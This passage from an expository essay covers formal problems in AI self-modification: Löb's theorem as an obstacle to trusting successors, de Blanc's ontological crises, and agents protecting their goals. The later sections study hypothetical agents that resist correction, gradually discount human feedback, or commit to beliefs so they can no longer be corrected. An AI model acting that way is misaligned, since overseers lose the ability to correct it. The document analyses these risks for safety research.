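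An agent can't check every decision of a more intelligent successor in advance, since it would hardly need the successor if it could. The agent instead needs a general argument that whatever the successor decides to do will be safe. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

Suppose the robot and its successor use the same axioms and act only when they have proved an action safe. The robot might reason about a tram crossing as follows:

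1. The successor will cross only if it has proved that crossing is safe.
2. So if the successor crosses, a proof exists that crossing is safe.
3. If a proof exists that crossing is safe, then crossing is safe.
4. So if the successor crosses, crossing is safe.

The problem with step 3 is **Löb's theorem**, which applies to any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X", it can also prove X. So the robot can prove step 3 only if it can already prove that crossing is safe, in which case it didn't need to rely on the successor's judgement. If the robot adopted step 3 as a general rule for all claims, it could prove anything, including false claims such as "it is safe to drive into a canal".

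The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the system can prove "if X is provable, then X". Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then X".

- Assume that S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, because it can check the proof. Combining this with S gives a proof of X.
- X is therefore provable, so by the starting supposition X is true.
- This shows that if S is provable, then X is true. But that is exactly what S states, so the system has proved S.
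- S is therefore provable, and X follows.

An agent can still prove things about a successor with weaker axioms. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with showing that an agent can trust, in this sense, only a reasoner strictly weaker than itself. This conflicts with self-improvement, because each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

Several proposals try to avoid this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two earlier ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength. It also proposes replacing provable truth with a weaker notion of what an agent is entitled to assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules of reasoning about knowledge and belief so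 that the proof of Löb's theorem no longer works. It finds that many standard models of agents in game theory and computer science become inconsistent if the agents can form sentences like S.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent has to believe, without proof, that its own reasoning is sound, or it could never act on a conclusion. It can extend the same belief to any proof from the same axioms, whoever found it. This seems sensible, but it assumes the reliability that the agent wanted to establish. The agent could instead prove only that an action is safe for reasoning up to a fixed depth, but according to the lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, this fails when the agent needs to reason more deeply.

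An agent can also give up certainty and build a successor that it judges to be probably trustworthy. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They also give preliminary results on when expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time. However, even a small chance of losing the goal at each rewrite adds up over many generations.

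Proof may still be useful for narrower claims. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a system should accept a change to itself only if the change comes with a proof. This makes it possible to prove properties of the system even as it changes. The robot might use this method to prove that no new version of its software can send the motor a command above a certain speed.

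Proving that the robot will never hurt anyone is much harder, because that also depends on the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent's proofs about its environment rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. A proof that the robot stops safely on wet roads won't help if the road is icy. An AI that doesn't use proofs to make decisions can avoid Löb's theorem but still have Salib's problem of passing on a goal it can't read.

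### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

Even an agent that copies its goal perfectly may later be unable to tell what the goal requires. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an agent's model of what exists in its environment its "ontology". An **ontological crisis** occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so it has to work out what its goal now means.

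In a simpler example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc proposes matching each new place with one or more old places, using probabilities where the match is uncertain, and matching old places to new ones in the same way. To test a match, the agent translates a new place into the old model, predicts what would happen if it moved left or right, and translates the answer back. The result should be close to the new model's prediction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. A computer searches for the translations with the smallest total disagreement, measured by KL divergence. The best result from ten searches was as follows,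 with places numbered from the left:

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The value of a new place is the average value of the old places that match it. The old goal gave a value of 1 to old place 4 and zero to the rest, so the new goal gives 1 to new place 5 and zero to the rest. The agent should go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. One could perhaps argue for new place 4 instead, since it is as far from the left end as old place 4 was.

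The answer is less clear if the original goal was to stand in the second place from the left. New place 2 then has a value of 1, and the middle place has a value of about 0.5. If each new place must match exactly one old place, the middle place could match old place 2 or old place 3. These two translations are mirror images, so they fit the models equally well, but standing in the middle place achieves the goal under only one of them. Better predictions can't settle the choice, so the agent would have to know why its designers wanted it to stand in the second place.

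The delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose its first model treats each customer as a fixed point on a map, and the robot later learns that customers are people who move around. "Take the parcel to the customer" could now mean going to the person or to the person's home. Both meanings fit every past delivery to someone who was at home. This is similar to the ambiguity behind goal misgeneralisation, but here it arises when the robot learns more, even if its original goal was exactly what the company intended.

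De Blanc acknowledges that the method is a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. Even for the corridor, it found several different solutions when the search started from different points. Designers could avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which don't depend on its theory of the world. But then the robot might seek the signal that records a delivery rather than the delivery itself. Similarly, the model of Everitt and colleagues defines goals over sequences of actions and observations, so their theorem doesn't address ontological crises.

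### Protecting a goal against correction

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent given the wrong goal would resist its designers' attempts to change that goal. In the numerical example, a change that would make the robot stop delivering parcels is worth only 0.8 to the robot, whether the robot or the company makes the change.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent could also become harder to correct without openly resisting. They call an agent **teachable** if it can still learn from new human feedback and apply the lesson to other cases after any changes it is allowed to make to itself. It could lose this ability by discarding concepts it needs to understand the feedback, giving the feedback less weight, or rejecting changes that would make it easier to correct. For example, if the robot halved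 the weight of the company's corrections every month, after six months each correction would have one sixty-fourth of its original effect. The robot could still deliver parcels well, so ordinary tests might not reveal the problem.

Part of this argument has a mathematical basis. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier result that guarantees of learning from any distribution of data hold only if there is a limit on the capacity of all the models an agent could turn itself into. Without such a limit, a few corrections may not be enough to guide the agent, because it may overfit by learning each one as an exception. But an agent can lose this guarantee and still be able to learn, as the success of very large networks shows.

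Wang and colleagues conjecture that agents would have a reason to become less teachable. They suggest that if corrections tend to lower an agent's expected score, the agent may change itself so that corrections have less effect. This is plausible for corrections to its goal, since it resembles the resistance that Everitt and colleagues describe. But the same agent would benefit from corrections to its skills, such as a warning about ice, and would lose this useful advice too unless it could tell the two kinds apart.

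Wang and colleagues' experiment, which they describe as a toy illustration, tests a much narrower point. They trained one simple classifier up to a fixed limit and another more than twice as much. Both got about 92% of ordinary test cases right. They then gave both the same small set of corrections and measured how much each improved on other cases that needed the same kind of correction. Accuracy rose by 0.0050 in the first classifier and 0.0044 in the second, a gain about 12% smaller. Both gains are tiny, and the difference between them is much smaller than the reported margins of about 0.003 to 0.004. Neither classifier chose to modify itself, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent would make itself less teachable on purpose. Research on loss of plasticity provides clearer evidence that systems can keep their skills while losing the ability to learn.

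Wang and colleagues propose testing for teachability directly, by giving a system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Before each change to itself, a self-modifying agent would have to pass two checks, one that the change doesn't make it worse at its task and another that it doesn't make it harder to correct. The agent must not be able to rewrite these checks. They accept that this would reduce performance somewhat, since capacity reserved for future corrections can't be used for the present task.

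These checks would restrain an agent that had a reason to resist correction, but designers could also try to remove that reason. Everitt and colleagues warn that if an agent learns what people want by repeatedly replacing its goal, a realistic agent will prefer to stop learning, because its present goal gives it no reason to adopt the next one. Designers could instead give the robot a fixed goal of doing what the company wants, and leave it uncertain about what that is. New information would then change the robot's beliefs but not its goal, so it could keep learning while protecting that goal.

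However, the robot may become less willing to learn as it grows more confident. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the company wants parcels in lockers and a 40% chance that it wants them on doorsteps. If the robot commits itself to lockers, it has, by its own estimate, a 60% chance of doing the right thing. If it stays open to correction, it expects to lose 2% of its deliveries while finding out what the company wants and to get the other 98% right, so staying open is clearly better. But once the robot is 99% sure about lockers, committing itself looks slightly better, even though it could then no longer find out if it was wrong.

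Wang and colleagues recommend making the agent permanently uncertain about human goals and unable to modify that uncertainty. This would keep the agent from rejecting correction too early, but it would also limit how far the agent could act on what it had correctly learned. Its designers would have to decide how much uncertainty to require before they knew how often the agent would be wrong.
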